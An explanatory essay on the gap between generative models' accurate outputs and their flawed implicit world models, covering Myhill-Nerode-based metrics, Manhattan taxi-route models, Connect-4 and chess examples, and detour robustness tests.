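# When a generative model performs well but has the wrong model of the world, and how this sets users up to fail

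## What a model does and what it takes the world to be

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples to produce more of the same kind, such as sentences, chess moves or driving directions. People usually judge it by its explicit behaviour, meaning its output on the task it was built for. That output also implies something about the world behind the task, such as which streets meet at a corner or where the pieces stand on a board, although no programmer specified this. Researchers call this the program's implicit world model, and it can be badly wrong even when nearly every answer is right.

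Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave an invited talk on this gap, *AI's Models of the World, and Ours*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on 15 July 2025. He drew in particular on a model that has learned to find shortest paths and then meets an unexpected detour, and on a model that has learned to win at chess and then gets a weaker partner who makes some of the moves. In both situations, the system no longer controls every step. It may have to continue from a position it would not have chosen, or leave someone else to continue from one it chose.

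Kleinberg claims that when a system's model of the world differs from ours, the system can inadvertently "set us up to fail", and that researchers can measure this. A system could set someone up to fail, for example, by giving them a route that includes a street that does not exist.

### Learning a town from its trips

An example town has nine corners in a three-by-three grid, with two-way streets between neighbouring corners. The record of a trip lists the origin, the destination, the moves (north, east and so on) and an end marker, in that order. Each item is a token. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on Manhattan taxi trips written in this form. The models found routes very well until they had to handle detours.

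*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the model as learning to predict each token from the tokens before it. During training, the model receives the start of a recorded trip and gives every possible next token a probability. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would get a slightly higher probability next time. These small adjustments add up over a great many trips. To produce a new route, the model takes an origin and a destination, picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it reaches the end marker.

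Nobody gives the program a map. Vafa and colleagues point out that if it recovered the layout anyway, the result would be a map of a city that no one had mapped. But training rewards the program for matching what drivers did, and a street that nobody uses is as absent from those records as a street that does not exist. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in chess, where a model trained to predict the next token in strong games has no way to distinguish illegal moves from bad ones.

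Defining a correct model of the town requires the idea of a state, which is everything about the present situation that determines what can validly come next. In the town, the state is the current corner and the destination. The corner determines which moves are possible, and the destination determines where the end marker is valid. The route the car took to its corner makes no difference. Nine corners and nine destinations give 81 states, plus one for a trip that has ended.

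A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a finite set of states with rules for which state each token leads to. The standard notation is W = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where Q is the set of states, Σ is the set of tokens, δ maps a state and a token to the next state, q₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of valid states. Vafa and colleagues add a reject state that has no way out. Every invalid token leads to it, such as driving west from the western edge of town.

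The part of a trip already given is a prefix, and a sequence that may follow it is a continuation. Suppose two cars leave the southwest corner for the northeast one. One drives east and then north, and the other drives north and then east. Their prefixes differ, but both cars are at the centre with the same destination, so they are in the same state and have the same valid continuations. For example, "east, north, end" takes both cars to their destination, while "north, north" takes both off the map.

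A detour should be harmless for the same reason. If roadworks at the centre force the first car west, its new corner and unchanged destination are together just another of the 82 states. A program whose outputs depend only on the state can continue from there, but one whose outputs depend on what trips usually look like may get lost, because few recorded trips double back like this one.

Everything so far concerns the program's input and output tokens. A probe is a way to study its internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while reading a prefix. Researchers collect these numbers for many prefixes where they know which corner the car has reached, then train a small classifier to predict the corner from the numbers alone. If the classifier also succeeds on new prefixes, the activity contains information about where the car is.

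### Three meanings of "has a world model"

The term "world model" lacks a precise definition, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. People use the term for at least three separate claims.

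Performing well can mean that the model's outputs follow the rules. Vafa and colleagues define this exactly. For a valid state q and a prefix s that leads to it, let L^W(q) be the set of valid continuations from that state, and L^m(s) the set of continuations the model can produce after that prefix. The model recovers the world if L^W(q) = L^m(s) for every such q and s. (Trained models give every token a nonzero probability, so in practice "can produce" means "produces with a probability above some small threshold".) Balogh and Jelasity use a weaker condition, soundness, which requires only that the model never produce an invalid continuation after a valid prefix, even if there are valid ones it would never produce. Good outputs may not even require knowing the world. The ICML abstract mentions theoretical results in which an agent generates successfully although it provably cannot identify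 the model it is generating from.

Li and colleagues would not say that a program has a world model just because its outputs are perfect. Their counterexample is a tic-tac-toe program that looks up the sequence of moves in a table and reads off the next board. It never errs, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The distinction may hardly matter in tic-tac-toe, where a game lasts at most nine moves and a table can hold every game. It matters more in the town, where a car can circle the block indefinitely. No finite table covers every trip, so a program that relies on one will fail at some trip longer than any in its table. Li and colleagues give a similar reason for looking inside a model, which is that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to conditions outside the test.

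Their own definition therefore concerns whether the network's internal activity encodes the state. In the town example, let W now stand for the town with the car in it, X for the record of moves, Z for the network's internal activity, and M for the simplified picture that interests the researcher, here the car's corner. There are two ways to get from W to M. One is to look at the car and mark its corner on a plan (φ). The other is to write down the moves (α), run them through the first part of the network (f₁), and apply a probe to the activity (g). The network contains a world model if both ways give the same answer, φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, at least to a good approximation. Both φ and g have to be simple, and g is typically linear. An elaborate enough probe could compute the corner from the moves by itself, so its success would be little evidence about the network.

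Even a simple probe can find a car's position in a program that has merely copied its input. In the nine-corner town, the car's east-west position is its starting position plus its moves east minus its moves west, and its north-south position is calculated the same way. Position is therefore a linear function of the recorded moves, so a linear probe can compute it from a copy of them. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function can recover it from the input. They call it "emergent" only if no such function can recover it from the output either, which excludes a program whose task is to announce its corner after every move.

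A probe that finds a map of the real world in a language model may be finding, in large part, information that was already in the word statistics. Earlier researchers had trained probes on Llama-2, a language model from Meta, that predicted the coordinates of places from their names with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other in text and involve no network reading the name. On the same 39,585 places, these probes reached 0.50 to 0.59. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusing places that share a name, did as well as a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. Llama-2 still did better, and Barenholtz's comparison does not address experiments on cause and effect.

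The remaining claim, and the strongest, is that the model uses the encoding to choose its outputs. Li and colleagues call this a causal world model. They imagine a network that holds the state in one part of its activity while its later layers read only the other part. A probe would find the state even though it had no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers intervene on the encoding. In the town, they would change the encoded corner from the centre to the western edge, leave the rest alone, and see whether the program stops proposing to drive west. Li and colleagues give an example of a successful intervention on a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the network's builders held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.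 The neuron influences the output without fully determining it, so Li and colleagues count it as causal but not "causally complete".

### When the state is there but goes unused

Experiments suggest that language models often encode a state but fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) set models a puzzle much like the town. They put an unrelated word on each point of a grid and gave the models the sequence of words passed on a long random walk over it. The models' internal representations of the words came to mirror the layout of the grid. The researchers then showed the models a few pairs of words that followed a rule such as "two steps down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The open-weights models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect, mostly struggled; about 40% on the four-by-four grid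 was among their better results. Some of them scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain the whole failure. Lepori and colleagues call a representation like this "inert", as opposed to "deployable". They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. These did considerably better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

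An inert encoding can become useful without becoming more accurate. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed solved puzzles in the prompt before the real one, each with the same layout but different words on it. Accuracy rose on all five layouts in all three Qwen3 models they studied in detail. Probes recovered the layout about equally well with or without the solved puzzles, but the encoding's location in the model's activity changed. Erasing the encoding also harmed predictions more, relative to erasing random directions, when the prompt included solved puzzles. The comparison doesn't exclude every alternative, since it has no control for erasing other information relevant to the task, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful probe settles how a model works.

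Balogh and Jelasity found that chess models can make illegal moves even when they encode the board correctly. Their models with the most training data proposed legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but an opponent who chose legal moves to cause trouble could lead each of them to an illegal one. In one version of this attack, the opponent tried to make the probe misread the board from the model's activity. The models with the most data and ordinary next-token training made illegal moves under this attack, but in more than four out of five cases the board the probe read was good enough to rule the move out. The models had the information but seem not to have relied on it when choosing the move. This may not hold for every game or network, since earlier work on Othello argued for a causal link between encoded boards and moves.

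Only the outputs matter to somebody in the car, but nobody can test every prefix. An encoding shown to drive the outputs would be some reason to expect sensible behaviour on untested prefixes, whereas one that a probe can find but that has no effect on the outputs would not.

### Three mismatches

The ICML abstract describes a single mismatch, between the system's model of the world and ours. Several different failures fit that description, and separating three of them makes the discussion clearer. This division does not come from Kleinberg's talk.

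The system may be wrong about the actual world. For example, its directions might imply that there is a street where there is a wall, or that the two cars at the centre of town are in different places when they are in the same place. Researchers can measure this error without involving users whenever they have the true map or the rulebook.

A system can also have an accurate model of the world but fail to account for the partner who must act next. Programmers write the rules of chess into a conventional engine, so it represents correctly how each piece moves. Yet engines that aim for near-optimal moves make inadequate partners for weaker engines, according to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), because their design takes no account of other agents. Such an engine might leave its partner in a position that only one difficult move can save, when the partner will not find that move. Similarly,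 a route-finder with an accurate map has this fault if it sends a nervous learner driver across six lanes of traffic.

Finally, the user may have a wrong picture of the system. A driver who has followed three hundred good routes will reasonably assume that the program has an accurate map of the town, and will trust it when a road is closed. That assumption may be false even though every route was good. An accurate map would not prevent every mistake of this kind, because the driver might still assume that the program receives news of roadworks when its records stopped last year.

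One bad trip can involve all of these. Roadworks divert the car onto streets that the program has mapped wrongly, the driver follows the next instruction because the earlier ones were good, and the driver doesn't know the town well enough to find the way back.

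## A Connect-4 variant in which a player who ignores the board is almost always legal

A program can keep no record of the board and still make almost no invalid moves. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each of which holds n disks. Unlike ordinary Connect-4, the game continues after somebody gets four in a row and ends when the board is full, after 7n moves. Each move is a token from 1 to 7 that gives the column, and a move is invalid only if that column is full. The state is therefore just the number of disks in each column.

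One program that ignores the board gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every move. Each column can hold from 0 to n disks, so there are (n + 1)^7 states. In n^7 of them no column is full, so any move is valid. The program's next move is therefore certain to be valid in (n/(n + 1))^7 of all states, which is only 34% on a board of the usual height, six, but 99.3% when n = 1000. In nearly all the remaining states at that height, only one column is full, so the program still has a 6/7 chance of making a valid move. Averaged over all states, its next move is valid with probability n/(n + 1), or 99.9% when n = 1000.

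Researchers often judge a model by the next-token test, the share of its top predictions that are valid. If the test sampled uniformly from all possible states, this program would score almost perfectly. Yet it has practically no chance of playing a whole legal game. To fill the board without an illegal move, it would have to pick each column exactly 1000 times in 7000 random choices. The probability of that is 7000!/((1000!)^7 × 7^7000), or about one in 94 billion.

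### Differences that take many moves to appear

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s, explains what the next-token test misses. Two prefixes are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. According to the theorem, a DFA can describe a set of rules if and only if the prefixes form a finite number of groups under this definition, and the smallest such DFA has one state per group. So for any two different states of that DFA, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other.

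That continuation may be very long. With n = 1000, compare an empty board with one that has 100 disks in column 1 and none elsewhere. The same moves are valid on both boards until players have added 900 disks to column 1. The 901st fits only on the board that started empty, so a test must look at least 901 moves ahead to distinguish the two.

Vafa and colleagues give names to the two sets of continuations involved here. The Myhill-Nerode interior of two states q₁ and q₂ contains every continuation that is valid from both. The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, cut off at the token where the difference appears:

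MNI(q₁, q₂) = L^W(q₁) ∩ L^W(q₂)

MNB(q₁, q₂) = {a₁…aₖ in L^W(q₁) but not in L^W(q₂), with a₁…aⱼ in MNI(q₁, q₂) for every j < k}

The boundary depends on which state comes first. From the empty board to the one with 100 disks, it includes the run of 901 moves in column 1. In the other direction it contains nothing, because any sequence that fits on the fuller board also fits on the empty one. The theorem guarantees only that the boundary contains at least one sequence in at least one direction.

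A one-token test can detect a difference only where the boundary contains a one-token continuation. When Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns, one of their trained taxi models treated all pairs of same-state prefixes alike, but with longer continuations it did so for only about half.

### Why nearly exact prediction is not enough

The next-token test has a sound basis. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the world if and only if it satisfies exact next-token prediction, meaning that after every valid prefix it gives positive probability to all the valid tokens and to no others.

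A model that can produce all the valid continuations and nothing else is also exact for next tokens, because a single token is itself a continuation. Conversely, a model that is exact for next tokens can produce every valid continuation. It can produce the first token, and since the prefix is still valid with that token added, it can produce the next one too, and so on to the end. An invalid continuation must contain a first token that breaks the rules, and the model gives that token zero probability, so it cannot produce the continuation.

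The argument requires exact predictions at every step. A mistake after one prefix affects every continuation of that prefix, and an average over prefixes doesn't measure how many continuations are affected. In tall cumulative Connect-4, knowing the board doesn't help a player choose a legal next move in over 99% of states. The program's errors all occur in the remaining states, and every complete game passes through some of those.

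The usual test is also weaker than the condition in the proof because it checks only the model's top prediction, so a model that wrongly rules out some valid moves can still score 100%.

Even if a model predicted perfectly, we would not know how it represents the situation internally. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't push it to condense the past into a compact state. The researchers therefore also train the network to predict its next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a network predicts both the next token and its next state perfectly, its internal state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future.

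### Scoring the differences a model draws

To measure how far a model is from recovery, Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary with the one the model implies. Take two prefixes, s₁ and s₂, that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The model's boundary, MNB^m(s₁, s₂), has the same definition as the true boundary MNB^W(q₁, q₂), but uses the continuations the model can produce instead of the valid ones. Two fractions compare them, where the bars count the members of a set and ∖ means "but not in":

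recall = |MNB^W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L^m(s₁) ∖ L^m(s₂))| / |MNB^W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |MNB^m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L^W(q₁) ∖ L^W(q₂))| / |MNB^m(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Distinction recall and distinction precision are the averages of these over many random pairs of prefixes that lead to different states.

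If both prefixes lead to the same state, there are no real differences between them, so recall is undefined and only precision can be measured. The numerator of precision is always zero, so a pair scores 0 if the model distinguishes the prefixes at all. If it doesn't, the fraction is 0/0, and Vafa and colleagues set the score to 1. Compression precision is the average of these scores.

In a small example with two columns of height two, 1-2 means a disk in column 1 followed by a disk in column 2. The prefixes 1-2 and 2-1 reach the same state, with one disk in each column, and the valid continuations from there are 1, 2, 1-2 and 2-1. The prefix 1-1 reaches a different state, with column 1 full and column 2 empty, from which only 2 and 2-2 are valid. The boundary from the state after 1-1 to the state after 1-2 is the single continuation 2-2, because column 2 has room for two more disks in the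 first state but only one in the second.

The uniform program can produce any sequence after any prefix, so it never distinguishes one prefix from another. It treats 1-2 and 2-1 alike, so its compression score is 1. But it also accepts 2-2 after both 1-1 and 1-2, so it misses the one real difference between them and its distinction recall is 0. Its distinction precision is 0/0. The convention of counting 0/0 as 1 doesn't apply here, because it covers only pairs with no difference to find.

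Another program follows the rules except that it wrongly forbids column 1 after 2-1. With s₁ = 1-2 and s₂ = 2-1, its boundary is the single continuation 1, which it allows after 1-2 and forbids after 2-1. The two boards are identical, so this difference is false and the program scores 0 on compression for this pair. If s₁ and s₂ are swapped, the score is 1, because the program allows everything after 1-2 that it allows after 2-1. The next-token test cannot detect the fault, since the program never makes an illegal move. For the same reason, the adversarial opponents that Balogh and Jelasity used to force illegal chess moves would not expose it either. The program also distinguishes 1-1 from 1-2 perfectly.

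Distinction precision detects an error that recall misses when a program instead forbids column 2 after 1-2. The program correctly accepts 2-2 after 1-1 and rejects it after 1-2, so its recall is 1. However, it rejects 2-2 one move too early, because a single disk in column 2 is legal after 1-2. Its boundary is therefore 2 instead of 2-2. Since 2 is legal after both 1-1 and 1-2, the program's precision is 0.

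| Program | Compression precision (s₁ = 1-2, s₂ = 2-1) | Distinction precision (s₁ = 1-1, s₂ = 1-2) | Distinction recall (s₁ = 1-1, s₂ = 1-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses columns uniformly | 1 | 0/0 | 0 |
| Forbids column 1 after 2-1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forbids column 2 after 1-2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the rules exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A bad model can do well on either compression or distinction alone. A model that ignores the past gets perfect compression because it treats all prefixes alike, including those that lead to the same state. A model can also distinguish every pair of different states correctly but fail to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. One of the taxi models comes close to this.

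### The 1% cutoff

For a trained model, all of these scores depend on ε, the small probability threshold that determines what the model "can produce". Vafa and colleagues set ε at 0.01. Without a threshold, every trained model would get the same scores as the uniform program.

One can object that the 1% threshold is arbitrary, since the Myhill-Nerode theorem does not specify it. A model that gives a turn a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after an equivalent one fails the compression test, although the two predictions are almost the same. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 would not cause a failure. In a game with more than a hundred legal moves, a model that spread its probability evenly over exactly those moves would give each less than 1% and so appear to accept none of them.

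The best reply is to vary the threshold and see whether the conclusion changes. Vafa and colleagues did this for taxi models trained on shortest paths, on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and on random walks through the streets. The random-walk model had the best scores at the standard threshold, and it changed as follows:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
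|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold falls, the model accepts more tokens after every prefix. This removes false differences, but eventually it removes the real ones too, and the model starts to resemble the uniform program. No threshold in the table brings all three scores close to 1. The other two models never score above 0.48 on distinction precision or 0.34 on distinction recall.

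Vafa and colleagues also tried two rules without a fixed threshold. Top-p accepts the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The random-walk model did best with p = 0.999, scoring 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both distinction scores. Top-k accepts the k most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities. This check is less informative because the median intersection in their map has only two exits, so with k = 4 even a model with a perfect map would have to accept wrong turns there.

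Sampling introduces some error too, since a model's boundary is usually too large to list. For each pair of same-state prefixes, Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations that the model accepts after one prefix and checked whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. A small sample can miss a rejection, so the reported compression scores are upper bounds. For the shortest-path model, the score fell from 0.14 with 10 samples to 0.10 with 30.

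The conclusion that none of these models recovered the map seems safe, since it held under every setting. But a compression score means little without its threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes the random-walk model from failing more than half of its compression tests to passing about four in five, with almost no loss on distinction.

### Measuring without a threshold, or without the rules

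In *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (2025), Laufer and Kleinberg propose a definition that uses probabilities directly instead of sorting tokens into accepted and rejected. They have in mind rules people might want a language model to follow, such as grammatical constraints or a ban on hateful language. A model "(ε, δ)-matches" a DFA if its behaviour differs by at most ε after prefixes that lead to the same state and if, after prefixes that lead to different states, its probabilities for the continuations that the DFA treats differently diverge by at least δ. They introduce a quantity called Myhill-Nerode Divergence to measure this.

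These conditions correspond to compression and distinction, but ε is now a tolerance for differences instead of a minimum probability. Probabilities of 0.011 and 0.009 would count as nearly equal, so a small change in a model's probabilities no longer turns a pass into a complete failure. The uniform program would satisfy the ε condition perfectly and fail the δ condition for any δ above zero. Someone still has to decide how small ε and how large δ should be. Laufer and Kleinberg tried the framework on transformers trained on synthetic languages.

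All of these scores compare a model with a DFA that the researchers already have. Vafa and colleagues call the focus on DFAs their primary limitation, since the true world may be more complicated or unknown. For example, no DFA can describe the rule that brackets must match, because it would need a separate state for each number of unclosed brackets, and that number has no limit. Laufer and Kleinberg discuss extensions to languages of this kind. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the ideas of compression and distinction carry over to richer worlds, but leave this to future work.

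*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same ideas to the internal activity of transformers that write out intermediate steps before they answer. For two prompts that lead to the same state, its compression score is the number of neurons active on both, divided by the number active on either. For prompts that lead to different states, the distinction score is one minus that fraction. The paper concludes that these transformers do recover the automaton, even at the level of neurons. However, a network can encode a state without using it, and these scores measure only the encoding.

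In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) extract a DFA from a model to find out what rules it follows, without starting from the true ones. Their algorithm keeps a list of prefixes, one for each state found so far, and a list of test continuations. It treats two prefixes as different states when the model accepts some test continuation after one but not the other, which is the Myhill-Nerode criterion applied to the model. It then builds a DFA and checks it against strings the model generates. Whenever the DFA and the model differ on what may come next, the algorithm adds at least one state.

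Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on transformers trained on eleven artificial languages, whose true DFAs had between 2 and 86 states. One language, parity, contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A two-state DFA can recognize it, but the DFA extracted from an imperfectly trained parity model was much larger. By comparing extracted DFAs with the true ones, they found specific strings that their imperfect models got wrong, even though every string those models had generated for the extraction was valid.

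We still need the true rules to call one of the model's states a mistake, even though the extraction works without them. The method also uses a cutoff to decide which tokens the model accepts, so the same objection applies to the choice of threshold. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that poorly trained models typically correspond to DFAs with thousands of states, and that their algorithm becomes slow after finding about a thousand. The large vocabularies of ordinary language models would slow it further.

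## Taxi directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested models on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch from one intersection to the next as a street. As in the nine-corner town, a state is the current intersection paired with a destination, so there are about 21 million states. The moves are the eight compass directions.

The taxi records, from early 2014, give only the places where passengers got in and out, so the researchers had to supply the routes themselves. They did this in three ways, to see how the choice of routes affects what a model learns:

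| Training set | Method | Routes | Tokens | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route for each taxi ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | The shortest route after lengthening streets at random to imitate traffic, with 50 versions of the traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random intersection, for 3 to 100 moves | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |

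Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained a small and a large model on each set, and analysed whichever did better on routes that were not in the training data. In a random walk, the "destination" is wherever the walk stops.

All three models gave good directions. For pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of these pairs, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were the shortest under one of the 50 versions of the traffic. The scores for their implicit maps were much worse:

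| Model | Next-token test | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

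The shortest-path model does almost as well as the true map on the next-token test and the probe. But its compression score is only 0.10, meaning that it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike in about nine out of ten tests.

The random-walk model does much better, and the kind of route it trained on seems to matter more than the amount of data. Its training set has nearly forty times as many tokens as the shortest-path set. But the noisy model is as large as the random-walk model and trained on more tokens in total (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion), because it went through its data five times instead of once. It still scores about the same as the shortest-path model.

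### A city with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the city that the models' directions implied. They had each model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. An algorithm then put the true intersections on a blank map and followed each route turn by turn. If a turn was valid, the algorithm drew the true street. If no such street existed, it added one, choosing the endpoint that kept the rest of the route valid for as long as possible. An added street could be at most half a mile long, and no intersection could have more than four exits.

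The random-walk model's map has streets that leave an intersection to the north-west but lead east, and flyovers above other streets. The algorithm still could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. Allowing eight exits per intersection and streets up to a mile long reduced this number to 1,323, but the map still made no sense.

Random mistakes in writing out directions from a correct map, at the model's error rate, don't explain the flyovers. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, so the researchers took valid routes, changed a direction at random in 20% of them, and used the algorithm to draw the map again. The new map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one drawn from the model's routes.

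The control does not rule out that the model has a good map but loses track of its position. A driver with a perfect map who thinks she is three blocks north of her true position will make her next few turns as if she were there. To fit those turns onto the map, the algorithm has to draw a street from her true position to somewhere near the imagined one, which is a flyover. The control cannot produce this kind of error, because after each altered direction the rest of the route is still right for the car's true position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) makes a similar point, that a reconstruction from outputs cannot distinguish a bad map from a good map on which the model has lost its place.

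The models also did worse on the random pairs than on the usual ones, with their share of valid routes falling from above 95% to between 65% and 80%. This drop doesn't explain the strange maps, though, since the researchers got similar maps when they drew the pairs from the same distribution as the training data.

### Missed turns

The detour test shows what these faults could cost a driver. The model gives directions one at a time, always choosing the most likely next turn. At each move, with a fixed probability, the researchers replace that turn with another valid one and let the model continue from there. The replacement is either random or, in the "adversarial" version, the valid turn to which the model gives the lowest probability. They always make sure that the car can still reach its destination within the limit of 100 moves. The table gives the fraction of routes that were valid:

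| Model | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
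| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors are as large as 0.05, so small differences mean little.

For the shortest-path model, a single detour usually seems to be enough to make a trip fail. The routes in its data average about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, a trip of that length has a 32% chance of at least one detour, and 31% of the trips failed. This calculation is rough, because trips vary in length and detours make them longer, but it also fits the noisy model's results. That model's average trip of 52 moves has a 41% chance of a detour, and between 36% and 48% of its trips failed.

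Press accounts describe the test differently from the paper. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that if "we close just 1 percent of the possible streets", accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 67%. In the paper, the 1% is the chance, at each move, that the car takes a different turn from the one the model proposed, and every street stays open throughout the trip. Closing 1% of the streets would remove about 98 of them from the map, which would affect some trips repeatedly and others not at all. The 67% lies between the paper's figures of 69% and 66% for the shortest-path model. The article also reports that detours caused all the models to fail, but the random-walk model lost almost no accuracy until half of its moves were detours.

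A driver who has followed the shortest-path model's excellent directions for months may miss a turn and then be told to turn into a street that doesn't exist. A navigation app could reduce the problem by making a new request from the car's current position, since the model's input would then look like the start of an ordinary trip. But the app would need something other than the model, such as GPS, to track the car.

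### What good routes leave out

Every route in the shortest-path set is the shortest one between its origin and destination, so none doubles back, circles a block or recovers from a mistake. Training only corrects a model's predictions after partial routes that occur in the data, so it won't correct any bad predictions the model makes after a wrong turn.

Suppose a car bound for the library misses a turn and ends up at an unexpected corner. That state may well have occurred in training, since other trips to the library may have started at that corner or passed through it. If the model's predictions depended only on the state, it could use what it learned from those trips. But the car's prefix also includes its origin, and no shortest route from there to the library passes that corner, so training on shortest routes includes no prefix like this one. Random walks contain wrong turns of every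 kind, so training on them can correct the predictions that follow a wrong turn.

An experiment in *Dueling World Models* (2026) isolates the effect of leaving out a single state. A model learned to predict movement in a world of four rooms from 200,000 recorded moves. Each recording ended when the agent reached its goal, so no recorded move began there. The model could locate the agent almost exactly in every other cell, but when the agent stood on the goal, the model placed it 10.5 cells from its true position. Planning with this model never succeeded, even though it scored perfectly on the usual prediction tests. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal during data collection, planning succeeded every time, and the test scores did not change.

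*PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports something similar in a driving planner that learned from an expert's trajectories. The planner changed lanes correctly when an obstacle was a moderate distance ahead. When the researchers moved the car closer, the planner didn't steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle. The paper concludes that the planner had mostly memorized the expert's trajectories, and recommends more varied data. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes part of its model's trouble with new problems to training on "perfect" mazes, in which only one path connects any two points.

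The closest parallel to the taxi study uses much smaller maps. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids. The points had new names each time, so a model had to work out the layout from a walk in its prompt. One model learned to continue random walks, and on larger, five-by-five grids it still predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time. Another learned to give shortest paths after reading a walk that visits every point exactly once. It did this perfectly on four-by-four grids, but on a five-by-five grid it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite one.

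These percentages are not directly comparable, because predicting one valid step is easier than finding a whole shortest path. Experiments on the models' internal activity are more informative. When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activity for past directions from the eighth of the network's twelve layers onwards, the random-walk model could still complete loops perfectly. By that layer it had apparently computed its location and no longer depended on the past directions. The shortest-path model depended on them in every layer. Further training with random walks in its prompts made it more flexible but did not remove this dependence.

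A model trained on shortest paths can still learn about the layout. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found that two-layer transformers could learn to predict shortest paths on graphs of up to ten points. They did this by representing the graph's edges in a way that reflects its overall structure. But a ten-point graph is tiny compared with Manhattan, so there are far fewer situations that the training data could miss.

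### Bad turns and impossible turns

One objection to the scores is that the shortest-path model may have a good map and just avoid bad turns. If it gives a legal but poor turn a probability below 1%, the scores wrongly count that turn as one the model treats as impossible.

Even a navigator with a perfect map would do badly on distinction if she accepted only the best next turn. Her recall would be low because most of the continuations that tell two states apart are legal but poor, and she would reject them. Her precision would suffer too. If two cars were at the same corner with different destinations, she might accept only "east" for one and only "north" for the other. This would count as a false difference, because both cars can legally go east.

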